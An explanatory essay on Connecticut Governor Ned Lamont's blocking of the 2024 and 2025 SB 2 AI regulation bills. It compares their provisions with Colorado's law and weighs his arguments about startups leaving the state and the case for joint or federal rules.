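# Ned Lamont's argument against state-by-state AI regulation

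## The Connecticut AI bills and how they were stopped

Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, has been governor of Connecticut since January 2019. In 2024 and again in 2025 he stopped a bill that would have set general rules for how private companies build and use artificial intelligence. Congress had passed no such rules, and when the first bill came up no state had either. He argued that strict rules would send technology companies elsewhere, and that a small state should act together with others or leave the matter to Congress.

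Both bills came from James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Milford who co-chairs the General Law Committee and had earlier led the work on Connecticut's data privacy law. Both were numbered SB 2, a low number that marked them as priorities of the Senate's Democratic majority. Because Democrats also held the House and the governor's office, the dispute was mostly within their own party.

Lamont did not oppose AI laws in principle. In 2023 he signed a bill, written by Maroney and passed unanimously by the House, that made the state government disclose its own use of AI, according to the news site CT Mirror. The law also led to a working group of legislators, industry representatives, scientists and academics. *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), from the state's main business lobby, the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), reports that the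 group agreed on measures against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) and on training workers, but not on rules for private companies. Maroney's SB 2 (2024) included both the agreed measures and rules for private companies, and the fight over the next two years was almost entirely about those rules.

### What SB 2 (2024) required

Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening tool that scores each application, and a Connecticut manufacturer with 400 employees buys it and interviews only the top-scoring fifth of its applicants. Under the bill, a developer is anyone doing business in the state who builds or substantially modifies an AI system, so the software company is the developer. The manufacturer is the deployer because it uses a high-risk system.

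A high-risk system is one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it, according to *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. A consequential decision is one that materially affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets such things as a job, schooling, a loan, health care, housing, insurance or an essential government service. Decisions in criminal cases also count. A substantial factor is one that assists in the decision and could alter its outcome. The manufacturer's system would therefore be high-risk even if a manager picked the new hire from the shortlist, because the system's score had already determined who was on it.

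That test was broader than the one Maroney's committee had first approved. The committee text, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered only systems that someone had specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, to make a consequential decision or be the "controlling factor" in it. The bill that the Senate passed would probably have covered a manager who pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for a ranking, which the committee text probably would not have done.

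The committee text defined algorithmic discrimination, the harm at issue, as any condition in which an AI system materially increases the risk of unjustified differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a tool that never looked at anyone's sex. Suppose the screening tool learned from the manufacturer's past hiring to mark down gaps in employment, and so rejected more women than men. The result could count as discrimination if nothing about the job justified it.

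Under the bill, both companies would have owed consumers "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of this kind. The software company would have had to give the manufacturer documentation on the tool's intended use, training data, possible biases, performance and the steps taken against foreseeable risks. It would also have had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems. The manufacturer would have needed a risk management policy that named processes and staff. It would also have had to complete an impact assessment every year and after every substantial change to the tool, and keep each assessment for at least three years.

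Applicants would have received a notice that a high-risk system was in use and what it was for. An applicant whom the manufacturer turned down would have had the right to know the principal reason, the data behind the decision and where that data came from, and to correct any errors in it. The applicant could also have appealed, with human review where technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under the bill. The attorney general could have demanded a company's documentation, but until June 30, 2026 would have had to give the company 60 days to fix a violation. A company that met the bill's specific duties would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted the presumption, so the required paperwork, though a burden, would also have helped it defend itself. The bill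 would have left existing discrimination law in place, and the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities could still have acted under that law.

Accounts of the small-business exception conflict. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) describes it as freeing employers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from all reporting and notice duties, and from enforcement, if they did not train the system on their own data. Rice, citing the section, reads it as letting a qualifying business skip only the risk management program and the impact assessment, while still owing reasonable care and the consumer notices. Rice's reading seems safer. CBIA's practical complaint that the bill did not define "training" holds on either reading, because a small firm that tuned hiring software on its own records might lose the exception without knowing it.

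Sources also disagree on when the duties would have begun. The committee text gives July 1, 2025, as does Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, a report from the night of the Senate vote. Rice, writing the next day, gives February 1, 2026, which is the date in the bill as passed. The Senate appears to have changed the date by amendment, since BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the last full text of the bill on April 23 and a Senate amendment on April 24. The later date also fits FPF's *Setting the Stage*, which gives companies almost two years to prepare.

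### How a veto threat kills a bill

A Connecticut bill dies unless both chambers pass it before the session ends, and the speaker of the House decides which bills the House votes on. If a governor convinces the speaker that he will veto a bill, the speaker may not call a vote, and the bill then dies without a veto. In both years the speaker was Matt Ritter, a Democrat from Hartford.

In mid-April 2024 Ritter warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call SB 2 (2024) for a vote unless Maroney addressed the administration's concerns about its first seven sections, which regulated private companies. Maroney narrowed the bill and offered a compromise, but this did not satisfy Lamont. The Senate passed the bill anyway on April 24, 24 to 12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Industry was divided over the bill. Connecticut Public reported that Microsoft and IBM supported it and that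 the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, opposed it, while Maroney said that Google had moved from opposition to neutrality.

Lamont's office had so far only hinted at a veto. Not calling the bill would have spared Lamont from making an open threat, which he generally dislikes doing, but after the Senate vote Ritter wanted one. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he told reporters. Lamont then made the threat, which the *Connecticut Post* reported on Tuesday, May 7, and the session ended at midnight the next day without a House vote. Maroney called the outcome disappointing and told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2024), that Connecticut was losing its chance to lead.

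The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each chamber, and 24 of 36 senators is exactly two-thirds. Whether the House could have matched that is unknown, because it never voted. There was also no veto message, in which a governor must state formal objections to a bill, so Lamont's case against the bills is recorded mainly in interviews, press statements and the remarks of his officials.

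### The bill of 2025 and the late deal

Maroney returned the next year with a bill that had the same structure. The committee version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), again required reasonable care, starting October 1, 2026. It also added a third role, the "integrator", for a company that builds someone else's AI system into its own product.

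The later version was less strict in places. It defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that "results in any unlawful differential treatment or impact", so an increased risk of unjustified treatment was no longer enough. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to discrimination law that already bound every employer. An output also no longer counted as a substantial factor if a person had meaningfully considered the data behind it and had the power to change the result.

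These concessions did not persuade the administration, and on May 14, 2025, Maroney made much larger ones. Shortly before midnight, the Senate voted 32 to 4 to pass a rewritten bill that four Republican senators had co-sponsored. All 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans voted yes, as CT Mirror (2025) reported.

The concessions removed most of the original bill. *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis by the legislature's Office of Legislative Research, lists what was cut: the reasonable care duties; the separate provisions on developers, integrators and deployers; the provisions on general-purpose AI and synthetic content; and the term "algorithmic discrimination". Senator Gary Winfield of New Haven, a member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it". Senator Tony Hwang, one of the four Republicans who voted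 no, found it premature and overreaching even after the cuts.

The adopted amendment, also titled *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), left mainly a disclosure law. It kept the duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that would be obvious. For consequential decisions, it kept the requirements to give advance notice, explain adverse decisions and let people correct wrong data. The attorney general alone would have enforced these requirements, under the state's unfair trade practices law.

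Under the deal, the software company in the example would not have had to document its tool's biases, and the manufacturer would not have had to look for them. The deal also narrowed the right to appeal, so a rejected applicant could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data. If the tool marked a woman down for a career gap she really had, she could have learned why she was rejected, but the bill gave her no way to contest it.

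However, the deal widened the bill in one respect. CBIA objected in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) that the amendment had removed nearly all the exemptions, so that businesses in general now had to make the disclosures. The amendment did exempt health care organizations covered by federal medical privacy rules and people carrying out federal contracts, and it dropped insurance from the list of consequential decisions, but it restored the broader 2024 test for a substantial factor. A small employer using an off-the-shelf screening tool would have been more likely to have duties than under the committee version, though those duties would have been far lighter.

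The bill reached the House calendar on May 16, the last entry in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2025). Lamont threatened a veto and Ritter declined to call a vote, as they had with the earlier bill, and the session ended on June 4.

Lamont's position is clearer from this second refusal than from the first. In 2024 he could have been objecting to open-ended liability for discrimination or to the cost of annual assessments. By the time SB 2 (2025) left the Senate, it contained neither, and he still would not sign it. He must have objected even to a state disclosure rule for private companies, or to Connecticut acting early at all.

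### What Lamont accepted

The deepfake and training provisions were outside the seven sections of the 2024 bill that troubled the administration, and they failed only because the rest of the bill did. In 2025 legislators moved the main ones into the state budget bill, which Lamont signed. The new law made it a crime, from October 1, 2025, to share synthetic intimate images of a person without their consent. It also set aside $500,000 for an online AI academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs.

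A less noticed 2025 law, Senate Bill 1295, amended the state's existing privacy law to let consumers opt out of having automated systems use their personal data for significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. According to CT Mirror, it also gives them a right to question such decisions and, in housing cases, to correct inaccurate information before a new evaluation. Connecticut thus gained a few of the individual rights in SB 2 (2025), which failed in the same session. In 2026 Lamont signed a different AI law, Public Act 26-15, which requires disclosures about AI in employment decisions. According to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, that law does not address algorithmic discrimination.

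## The claim that strict rules would drive startups away

Lamont's main objection to Maroney's bills was economic. He never set it out in full, but his remarks and those of his officials amount to an argument with five steps:

1. Duties like those in SB 2 are expensive, above all for young companies. Lamont said so in general terms, and his Department of Economic and Community Development said it of early-stage businesses.
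2. Startups can choose which state to locate in. Lamont said this.
3. Connecticut is too small to make companies accept the cost. This came from Daniel O'Keefe, who heads that department, and from Speaker Ritter.
4. Existing law already deals with the harm, so new rules would add little. Lamont and O'Keefe both said this.
5. Connecticut should therefore not go first. Both men said this too.

### What Lamont and O'Keefe said

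On April 22, 2024, two days before the Senate first voted, Lamont's office called AI "a fast moving space" and said the state should not "stymie innovation", Connecticut Public reported. Lazzaro (2024), in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*, quotes him as worrying in early May that if the rules were too burdensome, "all the startups around AI" would be "in Georgia or Texas". He also doubted that anyone would "want Connecticut to be the first one to do it".

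In 2025 Lamont talked more about whether the state needed new rules at all. In Bloomberg Law's *Democratic Governors Seek AI Middle Path Policy Under Trump* (2025), published that January, he said the question was what to do, and that "the idea you got to do something never impresses me." On May 14, before the Senate debated the second bill, he said that "our consumer protections laws are really strong" (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). He also expected Connecticut's rules to be "stricter and broader than most".

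O'Keefe, a former technology investor who is also the state's chief innovation officer, made the case at greater length when he testified to the General Law Committee on February 26, 2025. "We're too early here," he said, adding that Connecticut has 1% of the US population. CT Mirror reported that he predicted a "chilling effect", with people taking the bill to mean that they could not take risks in the state. He also feared that companies would leave rather than comply, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the committee's summary of the testimony.

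Strict rules could lead founders to start their companies elsewhere, or local firms to put off using AI, without driving any existing company out of Connecticut. In these remarks, neither Lamont nor O'Keefe named a company that planned to leave.

### Lamont's alternative, SB 1249

O'Keefe urged the committee to adopt the approach of Lamont's own 2025 bill, SB 1249, instead. Most of that bill was meant to attract companies. Connecticut Innovations, the state's venture capital arm, could have put up to $50 million into a fund for AI and quantum technology companies that were in Connecticut or moving significant operations there. O'Keefe's department would have planned a "sandbox", a program that lets companies test products for a limited time under fewer legal requirements. The state would also have published government data useful for building AI systems.

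According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis SB 1249* (2025), the one provision about harm would generally have prevented a company from defending itself against a legal claim by arguing that an AI system had committed the act. This applied to claims of discrimination and violations of the state's unfair trade practices law, among others. For chatbots and similar generative systems, a company could have had a defense if it clearly told people that they were dealing with a machine.

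Miller (2025) reported in *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes* that Lamont told the committee the provision would close "any potential loopholes". Miller also noted that individuals can sue under the unfair trade practices law, whereas only the attorney general could have enforced SB 2. Lamont's bill was tougher in that respect, but it created no duty to test a system for bias or to tell anyone that a system was in use.

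The committee approved SB 1249 by 20 votes to 1 on March 21, the same day it approved Maroney's bill. SB 1249 reached the Senate calendar on April 9 and went no further, according to the legislature's record of *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Where the duties applied

Companies mostly could not have escaped the duties by leaving Connecticut, although Lamont's prediction about Georgia and Texas assumes they could. Like SB 2 (2024), the committee text of SB 2 (2025) covered companies "doing business in this state", wherever they were based, and it defined a consumer as any Connecticut resident.

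If the company selling the résumé-screening tool had moved from Stamford to Austin but kept the Connecticut manufacturer as a customer, it would still have owed the manufacturer its documentation. A rival that had always been in Atlanta would have owed the same. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed the 2024 bill, made a similar point when it warned lawmakers that the compliance obligations "would reach far beyond Connecticut". A company that stayed in Stamford but sold only in other states would have owed very little, because the bill protected Connecticut residents and covered deployers only when they used a system in the state.

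Location would have mattered in some ways. A startup that screened its own job applicants with AI would have had fewer Connecticut applicants to notify after a move to Texas. O'Keefe's point about the message a law sends also does not depend on legal definitions, because a founder may avoid a state that seems hostile without reading the bill.

A company could also have avoided the rules by refusing Connecticut customers, and the state's size does matter here. If a startup has $2 million in annual sales spread evenly across the US population, about $20,000 comes from Connecticut. If compliance costs more than that, the startup may well stop selling there, wherever it is based. But that would mainly hurt Connecticut buyers such as the manufacturer, which is a different harm from the one Lamont described.

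Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, reported that Oak HC/FT, an investment firm that Lamont's wife, Annie, co-founded, had 19 AI companies in its portfolio, mostly in health care and finance. A spokesperson for the governor denied any conflict of interest and said that Oak had no investments in Connecticut. However, SB 2 (2025) could still have affected Oak's companies because it would have covered out-of-state companies with business in Connecticut. The article offers no evidence that the investments influenced Lamont's position, and Lamont had disclosed recusing himself from matters related to the firm.

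### What compliance would cost

Nobody has a good estimate of the cost. An article by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, gives a figure of about $20,000 per company for the first year, which it took from work by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute on a California rule. That work, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), repeats someone else's estimate, which is not quite $20,000.

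One cost estimate comes from economists whom California commissioned to assess new privacy regulations. One of the regulations required businesses to give notice before using automated systems for significant decisions and to let people opt out. The economists assumed this would take 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They estimated that a separate risk assessment would take 120 hours of mixed clerical, compliance and legal work and cost $6,768. A business subject to both would pay roughly $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, and 15% to 30% of that in each later year.

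Rinehart treats these numbers as a lower bound for other states, because Colorado's law and Connecticut's proposal had similar provisions. But he also calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable", with good reason. The economists based the programming hours on their own understanding of how the rule related to others they had discussed with industry experts. When Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first-year hours, their answers ranged from 80 to 730. The rule is also an imperfect match for the Connecticut bills, because it centers on an opt-out, while the bills relied on documentation, impact assessments and appeals.

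The only cost figure specific to Connecticut, about $224 million, comes from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 2 (2025). It covers the whole state, so it does not show what a three-person startup would pay.

Still, it is plausible, even without a precise number, that the cost would weigh more on startups. A cost of $30,000 is trivial for Microsoft but serious for three people with no revenue. Microsoft's and IBM's support for the 2024 bill, and Google's shift from opposition to neutrality, are therefore weak evidence against Lamont. Large companies already have compliance staff, and they may benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. The Consumer Technology Association, which has more than 1,000 members, most of them small or mid-sized, stayed opposed to the bill.

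Not all small Connecticut businesses agreed that strict rules would drive startups away. Matthew Wallace, the chief executive of VRSim, supported SB 2 (2025) partly because it limited testing to bias, which kept the added cost down. He also wanted the AI institute that the bill would have created to help firms like his. VRSim's operations manager, David Zboray, argued that without clear rules the sector would go to "a handful of tech giants". Rock Vitale, the founder of soEasie.com, backed the bill but asked for a small-business exemption. CBIA also asked for an exemption and warned that small employers might give up useful AI tools rather than comply.

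The committee exempted companies that used off-the-shelf AI from many deployer duties. This would have helped a small employer that bought a screening tool, but not a startup that built one, which is the kind of company Lamont was worried about.

Many of the other complaints came from organizations that are unlikely to move. Yale worried about the complexity and cost of compliance, and the state's private colleges asked for an exemption. Trinity Health, which owns St. Francis Hospital in Hartford, testified that the bill reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare". A hospital facing a burdensome rule would probably use less AI, which could harm patients, rather than relocate.

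None of these estimates fits the disclosure bill that the Senate passed in May 2025. Whatever the risk of startups leaving was in 2024, it should have been much smaller under this version.

### The evidence from Colorado

No company ever had to comply with Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, so any company that left because of it did so in anticipation. Governor Polis, who had his own worries about industry, signed it in May 2024. Xikis explains in *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* that legislators replaced it before it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

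The most prominent departure is Palantir, a data analytics firm that was Colorado's largest public company. It announced on February 17, 2026, that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the AI law in Complete Colorado's *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026). Her evidence is a sentence in Palantir's annual report in which the company noted that Colorado had passed an AI law with provisions resembling the European Union's. That sentence does not mention the move.

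Palantir gave no reason for the move in its announcement and did not answer questions from the Miami Herald (2026) about its motive. Another possible explanation is the local protests over its work for federal immigration enforcement, which the Colorado Sun (2026) reported. Palantir had also moved before, from California to Denver in 2020. Its new address was initially a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026), so it is unclear how much of the company moved. Palantir also had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, so it is not a startup.

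Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026) describes a broader count by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's foundation, which found that at least 98 companies had left or bypassed Colorado since 2019, 27 of them in 2025. The 2025 number is more than twice the average for the previous six years, so something may have changed around the time of the AI law. But the chamber mainly blames environmental and labor rules. The leading destinations included Texas, as Lamont might have predicted, but also California, which is known for strict regulation.

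The list also includes cases that have little to do with Colorado policy. The Colorado Sun found that it included Leprino, a Denver-based cheesemaker that closed a plant in California and shifted production to Texas. Another company on the list, the solar manufacturer Meyer Burger, dropped a planned Colorado factory when a major customer went bankrupt. The state's economic development office objected that the count ignored arrivals. It said 160 companies had chosen Colorado since 2019 under the state's main tax incentive, with nearly 43,000 projected jobs.

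People in a position to know the local industry offer better support for Lamont. In April 2026, 230 Colorado business and technology leaders published an open letter saying that founders and investors saw the state as "less predictable and less competitive". Many of the signers had opposed the AI law. But Dan Caruso, a telecom founder and investor who often speaks for the group, also complained about land use rules and the tone of state politics, and said he had no plans to leave. Colorado's attorney general also warned of a "competitive disadvantage" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). This is a notable concession because he would have enforced SB 24-205, but it is still a forecast.

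*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the pro-business research group Common Sense Institute, projected up to 30,359 lost jobs in Colorado's technology sector by 2030, and about 40,000 in six industries that use AI. The second figure assumes that production costs rise by 1%. If they rise by only 0.1%, most of that projected loss disappears.

Their report cites studies of what happened after the European Union's data protection regulation took effect. One found that monthly venture deals there fell by 17% to 26% relative to the United States, and another found that the number of new mobile apps fell by half. This suggests that technology rules can hurt young companies even when the rules apply wherever a company's customers are, so that it can't avoid them by moving. It may be the best evidence for Lamont's general worry, but it concerns investment and market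 entry rather than relocation, and the European law is much broader than a state AI law and covers a far larger share of the companies' home market.

There is little evidence that companies relocate over state AI laws. None of the Colorado cases shows a company leaving because of SB 24-205. Lamont could still be right, since the law never took effect and companies rarely publish all their reasons for moving.

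### Going first

The objection that Connecticut would be first stopped being literally true nine days after the state's 2024 session ended, when Polis signed Colorado's law. When Maroney returned with a new bill, O'Keefe objected that Connecticut would be the first state in the region and only the second in the country. Ritter said that "Colorado's not enough". At a business forum in June 2025, he joked about whether Connecticut would regulate the moon next, and argued that a company choosing a location could "go a lot of places" (Krechevsky, 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*).

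A sensible version of this argument is that waiting lets a state learn from another state's mistakes, and Polis was already seeking changes to the law he had signed. Lamont also had some basis for calling Connecticut's proposal unusually strict. Rice, of FPF, told the committee that the February 2025 draft would be among the most extensive AI laws in the country.

Waiting also has a drawback. Representative Roland Lemar, Maroney's co-chair, told O'Keefe that some academic research favors setting rules at the start of an industrial revolution, before practices become entrenched. O'Keefe did not respond. Maroney maintained that "good guardrails" promote innovation, according to MultiState's *Dueling Approaches Shape Connecticut's AI Policy* (2025). The evidence for this claim is no better than the evidence for Lamont's.

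### Is existing law enough?

Delaying regulation does more harm if AI is already hurting people. At the February 2025 hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, called SB 2 an attempt to prevent hypothetical harms. "We are looking at actual harms," Maroney answered, and pointed to housing discrimination by AI tools. Senator Winfield had argued in 2024 that society has biases built into it and that "AI picks up on it". Senator Saud Anwar, a physician, told the Senate that insurers were already using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second, and said, "We are already too late." A fast denial is not necessarily discriminatory, but a patient might reasonably want it explained.

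Lamont could reasonably reply that discrimination is already illegal, whether or not a computer is involved, and existing law can reach even some unintended bias. But the bias can be hard to find. If the screening tool marks women down for career gaps, each rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and the manufacturer may never check for a pattern. SB 1249 would have stopped the manufacturer from blaming the software in court, but a woman who did not know that software had scored her would have had little reason to sue.

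Connecticut's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which handles discrimination complaints under existing law, supported SB 2 (2025). Its director, Tanya Hughes, testified that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination, and that catching unintended bias takes careful and consistent oversight. Her testimony counts for more on this point than Lamont's general confidence in the state's consumer laws. But David McGuire of the American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut objected that the bill required companies to complete impact assessments without requiring them to fix the discrimination they found.

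## The claim that rules should be made jointly

Lamont's second argument was that AI rules should come from many states together or from Congress, not from Connecticut alone. That argument could hold even if existing law does too little about biased AI systems. But "coordinated rules" can mean three things, and each would leave a rejected job applicant in a very different position.

States could pass matching laws, so that a manufacturer with plants in Hartford and Denver would have to give job applicants in both cities the same notices. Congress could set a federal standard with one list of duties for the whole country. Or it could bar states from regulating AI without replacing their laws. Any of these would reduce the patchwork of state rules, but the last would leave applicants with only the general discrimination law they already had.

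### What Lamont asked for, and when

In May 2024 Lamont wanted Congress to lead on AI regulation. If Washington would not, "maybe the states should", but "as a collective". Lazzaro reported that he was not convinced that "you want 50 states each doing their own thing". He had also suggested that Connecticut "work with all the other governors". These remarks support either a federal standard or matching state laws.

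That autumn his office mentioned only the federal option. A spokeswoman said his position had not changed and that he supported federal regulation over "a patchwork set of laws in the states", according to Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations* (2024).

On May 14, 2025, Lamont told reporters he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut would be stricter than most. CT Mirror quoted no remedy from him then, but he offered one in June. In *CT leadership opposes federal AI regulation*, by the Connecticut public radio station WSHU, he called it "insane" to have fifty states going their own way. "Let's see the feds step up," he said, so that Facebook would not have to protect children "fifty different ways in fifty different states". He was calling for a federal standard only on children's online safety, not on hiring or lending,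 the main subjects of Maroney's bills.

Lamont's emphasis thus moved from joint state action to Congress between May 2024 and June 2025, then later moved partway back. In a January 2026 interview, reported in Hartford Business Journal's *Lamont proposes bill to protect kids from AI 'chatbots'* (2026), he still preferred national standards ("Not heavy-handed, but guardrails") but also wanted to see "what we should do as a region" if Washington stalled. He said states should be free to act, and that it made little sense for the federal government to step aside while also blocking them. He was rejecting preemption without federal standards, which none of his earlier remarks had supported either. By June 2026 he was saying the states could no longer wait for Washington.

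In May 2025 Lamont made two complaints, that state laws would differ and that Connecticut's would be strict. Joint rules would fix only the first. If all 50 states passed SB 2 (2024) word for word, there would be no patchwork, but every company would still have to complete the impact assessments. Chris Davis of CBIA told CT Mirror in January 2026 that business concerns were largely about piecemeal state action. But he also objected that repeated assessments implied that "every business is discriminating" until it proved otherwise, and he could say the same of a national law. Lamont also doubted whether the state needed new rules at all, and joint rules would not resolve that doubt.

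### How much the Connecticut and Colorado texts differed

Many state laws are costly mainly when they differ. Suppose that preparing for one state's law costs the software company $30,000, near the low end of the California estimate. Fifty unrelated laws could then cost it $1.5 million, while fifty identical laws would cost little more than $30,000, plus legal fees for confirming that they were identical. According to Mukherjee's undated account, O'Keefe argued on a podcast that startups should not need a team of lawyers to operate across state lines. That is a good argument against laws that conflict or diverge, but a much weaker one against laws that match.

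SB 2 (2024) and SB 24-205 nearly matched. Colorado's bill "closely follows the framework" of Maroney's, according to a policy brief by the Future of Privacy Forum. Its Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, acknowledged the influence, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Suppose the software company had sold its résumé-screening tool in both states to a manufacturer with plants in each. Rice's summary of the Connecticut bill and a companion sheet on Colorado's law from the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) make it possible to set most of the duties side by side:

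| | SB 2 (2024) | SB 24-205, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of both companies | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | The same, for risks arising from the tool's intended and contracted uses |
| Software company's public statement | Summary of its high-risk systems | List of its high-risk systems |
| Manufacturer's risk policy | Must name processes and staff | The same |
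| Manufacturer's impact assessment | Yearly and after each substantial change, kept for three years | The same |
| Notice to applicants | That a high-risk system is in use, and its purpose | The same |
| Rejected applicants | Explanation and appeal | Explanation and appeal |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Start date | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

The qualification about intended and contracted uses comes from the New Mexico Legislature's *Colorado's SB24-205*. The point about the manufacturer's paperwork comes from *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, an analysis by SIIA, a software trade group.

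The software company could have written much of its documentation once and used it for both plants. The manufacturer could also have saved work, because SB 2 (2024) let a deployer reuse an impact assessment completed for another relevant law. The bill also gave a defense to a company that found a violation through its own testing, fixed it and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company could therefore have built its compliance around a national framework instead of a Connecticut one.

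Some differences remained. Colorado required incident reporting, which Rice does not list for Connecticut, and the notices would have had to refer applicants to a different privacy law in each state. Colorado's attorney general was also expected to write further rules, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and could seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so overlooking a small difference in wording could have been expensive. But complying with Connecticut's bill would have cost a company already preparing for Colorado's law far less than starting again.

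Workday, a large seller of hiring software that had worked with Connecticut lawmakers, welcomed Colorado's law and hoped that other states would "align" with it for "a much-needed common approach". The company had an interest in rules it could accept. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that the Colorado bill originated in model legislation from an HR technology company.

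When Lamont called for collective action in early May 2024, Colorado's legislature was already considering a bill closely related to the one he was blocking. A Colorado Senate committee had heard it on April 24, the day the Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 (2024). Although two states are hardly a collective, signing SB 2 would have brought Connecticut closer to the joint action he called for.

Lamont can reasonably reply that matching laws may diverge after they are signed. Colorado delayed SB 24-205 and then replaced it. If Connecticut had enacted its own version in 2024, it would have had to revise its law to match Colorado's changes or become the outlier that Lamont feared.

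But blocking the bill did not prevent a patchwork. Lazzaro counted 18 states that had already passed narrow AI laws by May 2024. CT Mirror (2026) reported that legislators around the country had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 by early April. Most bills never become law, but a company that sells nationwide will face different state rules whether or not Connecticut adds to them.

### Maroney's working group

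Maroney was already doing what Lamont asked for, which is the most damaging fact for Lamont's position. Maroney announced plans for a group of state lawmakers to work on AI in May 2023, a year before Lamont's first veto threat. More than 60 lawmakers, from over half the states, began meeting that September. By late 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

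The group grew out of earlier work on data privacy, when lawmakers heard "loud and clear" that technology companies disliked a patchwork of state laws. Its members wanted to agree on concepts and definitions early, while leaving each state free to adapt its own bill. Maroney chaired a bipartisan steering committee with members from states as different as Texas, Florida, New York and Colorado. The Future of Privacy Forum, which is partly funded by corporations, convened the meetings. Colorado's law was partly a product of this work, according to the forum's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

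In an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 62 lawmakers from 32 states agreed on the need for strong privacy laws as a basis, a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision, and human oversight of important systems. They planned to release draft model bills by January 2025, and Maroney hoped more than a dozen states would pass legislation that year.

The administration and Ritter could answer that discussing rules with other states is different from enacting them. Maroney said that four states had passed some component of his bill in 2024, but only Colorado had enacted the comprehensive version. When Ritter and O'Keefe objected in February 2025 that too few states had acted, Virginia's legislature had passed a bill that its governor later vetoed, and CT Mirror reported that Rhode Island, New York and Massachusetts were still considering theirs. The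 working group also could not bind anyone. According to its own letter, a model bill from some members did not imply endorsement by the rest, and governors, whom Lamont had wanted to involve, were not running the group.

### What happens if every state waits

Ritter and O'Keefe were right about the count, but their rule cannot work if every state follows it. Suppose ten governors all favor a common law, but each will sign it only after three other states have. None of them signs, and each can truthfully say that too few others have acted. If Colorado then goes ahead anyway, the count rises only to one, so the rest still refuse. Each refusal keeps the count low, which gives other states a reason to refuse. Connecticut's leaders complained that too few states had acted, but their own refusal in 2025 helped keep the number low.

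A governor can break this deadlock by saying how many states would be enough. Lamont gave no number in these interviews. A small number might have been enough, since Connecticut became the fifth state with a comprehensive data privacy law in 2022, when Lamont was governor and there was no comparable federal law. A legislature can also pass a law that takes effect only once enough other states have joined. Connecticut did this in 2018 with the National Popular Vote compact, an agreement among states on how to choose the president. Lamont could have asked for a similar condition in SB 2.

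States sometimes converge without any formal agreement. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the largest AI models, shares several key definitions and requirements with a California law, CT Mirror reported in 2026. After Illinois enacted its own law that July, the Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) urged the 2027 legislature to follow these states. But California had to go first, and its much larger market gives companies more reason to pay attention than Connecticut's does.

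### Would Congress act?

A federal standard would avoid the deadlock if Congress were willing to write one. Senate President Martin Looney said in February 2025 that Trump's election had made federal action "impossible for the next four years". O'Keefe did not dispute this. In May, Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff said that congressional Republicans did not want to regulate AI and were trying to stop states from doing it. A month later, Lamont called for "the feds" to step up.

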